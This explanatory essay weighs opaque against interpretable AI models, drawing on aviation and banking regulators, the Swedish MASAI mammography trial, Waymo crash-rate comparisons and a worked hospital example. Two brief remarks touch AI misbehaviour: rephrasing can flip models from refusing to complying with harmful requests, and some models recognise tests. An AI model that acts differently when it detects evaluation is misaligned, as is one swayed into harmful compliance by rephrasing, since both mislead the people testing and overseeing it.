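The European Banking Authority (EBA) wants human bankers always to be able to explain to customers and regulators how they use AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). This is consistent with the Bank of England's position, because a bank may need an explanation to answer a customer's complaint even if that explanation rarely helps its staff notice a mistake beforehand.

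EASA told aviation authorities in September that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It warned that people may trust a system too much or too little, and it wants developers to plan for training, alerts, ways to override the system and recovery afterwards. It also suggested regulators ask whether the person can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. A pilot who can overrule a landing system in clear weather may be unable to do so in fog with another alarm sounding.

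According to EASA, a software tool that an aviation organisation uses in its work may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on its outputs without that verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. By this standard, a loan officer can't verify a model's recommendation just by reading the model's explanation, because the explanation isn't independent of the model, so she would have to check the payslip.

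## When is it reasonable to use an opaque model anyway?

If people often accept a model's mistakes even when they can read its reasons, it may be safer to pick the model that makes the fewest mistakes. Where a readable model is just as accurate, Rudin's argument applies and an organisation gains nothing by choosing an opaque one, but the choice is harder when the opaque model is more accurate.

### Drugs that nobody could explain

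The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. They use both because the drugs have been shown to work. London argued that when knowledge of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine, verifying that something works can matter more than explaining how.

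A convincing explanation can also be wrong. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats can kill. When researchers later ran a randomised trial, more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo.

London's comparison supports using opaque models that have passed a trial like that one. A high score on stored records is much weaker evidence, because the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data raised the score of every model that learned it.

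We can learn less from even a proper trial of a model than from a trial of a drug. A tablet made next year will contain the same chemical and act on much the same biology in Sweden and in Michigan. A model's performance depends on the scanner, how staff fill in the records and which patients come to the hospital, and its developers may replace it with a new version within months. Even phrasing can affect how a language model behaves. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

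London would limit each model to the specific tasks for which someone has verified its accuracy. This answers part of the objection, but a hospital that uses the model for the same task with a new scanner may not realise that the trial didn't cover that scanner.

### Is it a double standard?

People's accounts of their own decisions are often unreliable. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason.

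John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics of opaque models hold machines to a much higher standard of explanation than people. A judge has to state her reasons but doesn't have to describe what her neurons did, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations from machines should meet a similar standard.

Some laws already require the same explanation for human and machine decisions. Regulation B, for example, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan, whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision.

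Regulators have reasons when they ask more of machines than of people. A doctor who recommends six units of insulin can answer follow-up questions. If a nurse tells her that the patient has just vomited his lunch, she can change the dose, even if her system has no field for that information. She can also lose her licence for carelessness. Nobody can punish a model, although courts can hold its developer or the hospital responsible. Levy and Perl expect that if an authority published a system's highest acceptable failure rate, this would directly affect who is liable when it fails.

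On the other hand, testers can question a model in ways that are impossible with a person. They can run it on the same defendant's file twice and change only the race, whereas a judge would remember the first file. (Some general-purpose models now recognise tests, so this advantage isn't guaranteed.)

Copies of a model also share its mistakes, whereas a second radiologist may catch a cancer that the first one missed. Approving a driverless system puts the same software in thousands of cars, so it seems fair to ask for more evidence than for one person's driving licence.

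### Checking results instead of reasons

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) want regulators to rely more on validation, meaning making sure that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They argue that a validated diagnostic tool can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it, and that validation is often cheaper and more practical than explanation. They propose that independent bodies test systems before and after they enter use. They would still require developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant, so that validation doesn't become an excuse for opacity.

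This is a legal and policy argument, without measurements of which approach prevents more harm. Its weak point is that validation shows only how reliable a model is across a group of cases. The model can still be wrong about one person, as it was about Glenn Rodriguez, because someone entered a wrong answer.

A readable model's reasons can make up for its lower accuracy. Suppose an opaque model makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions about benefits, and a readable one makes 150. If the reasons help 40% of the people wronged by the readable model get their decisions corrected, 90 mistakes remain. The opaque model would then be worse, unless at least 10 of its mistakes were corrected too.

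For a mammogram or a car journey, people mostly care about the result, and researchers have measured the results of opaque systems in both.

### A trial with 100,000 women

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could examine the marked areas, but they couldn't see how the system arrived at its score.

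*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the AI or with the usual two readers. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

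| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main aim was to show that screening with AI leads to at most 20% more interval cancers than usual screening. The result was narrowly within that limit. The ratio of the rate with AI to the usual rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. There were too few interval cancers, about 82 with AI and 93 without, to show that the AI prevents them.

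The evidence that screening with AI finds more cancers is stronger. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier results from the trial, in which radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and 29% more cancers were detected. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it.

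The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without the AI. Finding them early may have spared some women a more advanced cancer, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. We can't tell from the interval-cancer results how many women were in each group. Gommers and colleagues report fewer invasive interval cancers with the AI (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), but only as descriptive figures.

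At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test the AI alone. It also took place in one country's screening programme, and the final results appeared three years after the last woman joined.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Researchers have to compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers because nobody has randomly assigned journeys to the two. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes the mileage needed for this comparison. Its cars use neural networks to interpret sensor data.

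The newest peer-reviewed comparison is by Waymo's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human rates calculated from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. They divided crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction relative to human drivers in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

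The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, has made an independent comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers first had to make the crash reports comparable, because driverless car companies had to report even a scratch, whereas people in the United States report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

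Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about the same, but Waymo had driven so little there that its figure is based on two crashes.

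Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than that of human drivers, partly because robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used data from all companies with driverless cars and found that their reported crashes injured someone less often than those of human drivers, but empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference.

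We can infer almost nothing about deaths from the 50 million miles. Human drivers had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would have had about 1.1 over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at the same rate, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−1.1), or 33%.

Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). These numbers are large enough to be good evidence about severe crashes, but no journal has reviewed them and they depend on Waymo's choice of comparison. For example, the company raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

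The choice of streets matters even more. For San Francisco, Waymo gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas theirs covers the wider urban area, including Oakland. Waymo calculates that its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues calculate 76% fewer.

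A good record also applies only to the system it was measured on. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to cities where Waymo doesn't yet operate. Cruise, a competitor, took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Researchers couldn't calculate a comparable crash rate for Cruise because companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data.

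### Ten hospitals

An average can also hide a failure in one place. Suppose ten hospitals each treat 100 patients with a certain disease. A transparent model detects the disease in 90% of them and an opaque model in 93%, which is 30 more patients. Then something changes at one hospital, perhaps its scanner, and the opaque model's detection rate there falls by half, while we assume the transparent model is unaffected.

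The result depends on what the hospital does about it. These figures are averages, so they include fractions of a patient:

| What happens at the affected hospital | Patients the opaque model's users find | Compared with the transparent model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the fault | 883.5 | 16.5 fewer |
| Staff notice after a fifth of the period and repair the model | 920.7 | 20.7 more |
| They notice equally soon and switch to the transparent model | 918.3 | 18.3 more |
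| They notice equally soon, but have only doctors who find 60% unaided | 894.3 | 5.7 fewer |

If nobody notices the fault, the opaque model goes from finding 30 more patients than the transparent one to finding about 16 fewer. If staff catch and repair it after a fifth of the period, the opaque model still finds about 21 more. The two models break even if the fault lasts for about 65% of the period, or nearly eight months of a year.

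If a faulty update halved the rate at all ten hospitals at once, the opaque model would lose its advantage after 24 days. A bigger advantage would take longer to lose. An opaque model that found 95% of patients would still have a slight advantage even if the fault at one hospital lasted for the whole period.

How soon staff notice that a model has got worse depends on how soon they learn which patients it missed. If they learn quickly, a simple rule might be enough, such as investigating whenever the model has missed at least four of the last ten patients it should have found. A model that finds 93% of these patients would trigger this rule by chance in fewer than one in 200 groups of ten. If that rate halved, the first ten patients after the drop would trigger the rule 88% of the time. But if missed patients only come back two years later, no rule can help much.

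Assuming that the transparent model is unaffected favours it. A new scanner might halve the transparent model's detection rate too, and if nobody noticed either fault, the opaque model would find about 28 more patients. The transparent model's advantage is that someone reading it may find the cause sooner. If staff repaired it after a fifth of the period while the opaque model's fault went unnoticed, the transparent model would find about 7 more patients than the opaque model.

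Even when the opaque model finds more patients overall, some people may be worse off. If staff repair the fault after a fifth of the period, the affected hospital finds about 84 of its 100 patients, compared with 90 using the transparent model. Better results at the other nine hospitals don't help the additional six or so patients missed at this one.

### Conditions that favour the opaque model

The hospital example suggests that an opaque model is a reasonable choice when its measured gain is large, its failures are noticed quickly and there is an adequate fallback. The conditions of use should also be stable, because any new scanner, city or software version could introduce a fault that earlier results don't cover. Finally, the model should be used only where nobody is owed reasons for individual outputs, since accuracy doesn't supply those reasons.

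Real systems rarely meet all of these conditions equally well:

| Condition | Breast screening with AI | Waymo's cars | Refusing loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large measured gain | More cancers found, but no proven fall in interval cancers | Large reduction in crashes | Often small, and has to be measured for each lender |
| Failures seen quickly | Up to two years for a missed cancer | Usually at once | Never, if the applicant would have repaid |
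| Stable use | Scanners and software change | Cities and software change | Applicants and the economy change |
| Workable fallback | Two radiologists, if there are enough | The car can usually stop | A readable model |
| No duty to give individual reasons | Further tests check the finding | Passengers need a safe journey | The law requires specific reasons |

Breast screening is a good candidate for an opaque model despite the slow feedback, because a radiologist still reads every mammogram. A clinic can also investigate before interval cancers appear if its detection rate suddenly drops, say from six cancers per 1,000 women to three.

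Lending meets the fewest of these conditions. The law doesn't strictly forbid an opaque model, but a lender that can't count the applicants it wrongly refuses may never notice the kind of fault in the hospital example.

Quick feedback doesn't help when even one failure is unacceptable. If a flight-control network crashes an airliner, the crash reveals the fault immediately, but too late to save the passengers. Limits such as EASA's ban on machine learning at the highest assurance levels are therefore reasonable, even if the network would probably be better than the system it replaces.

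### The harm of waiting

Refusing to use a better system also hurts people. At the rates Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have about 280 more police-reported crashes than Waymo's cars over 100 million miles. If a regulator kept driverless cars off the road until someone could explain their networks, and people drove those 100 million miles themselves, the delay would lead to those additional crashes. It would lead to fewer if many of the driverless trips were ones people would not otherwise have driven. Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel out their own benefit by putting more vehicles on the road.

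This harm is easy to overlook because its victims, unlike the person the Cruise car dragged, can't be identified. They are the people who would have avoided a crash if more cars had been driverless. According to Teoh and colleagues, the Cruise crash and a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber test car were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

But the argument only works if someone has measured the benefit. Before the trial of the heart drugs, a doctor who refused to prescribe them would also have seemed to be withholding a better treatment.

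The ten hospitals could start using the model at two sites instead of waiting or using it everywhere. They would give up 24 of the 30 extra patients in the first period, but would lose at most 93 patients, instead of 465, to an unnoticed software fault. They could also choose the two sites at random, as the Swedish researchers did when assigning women to groups, so that the delay at the other eight would at least allow a fair comparison.
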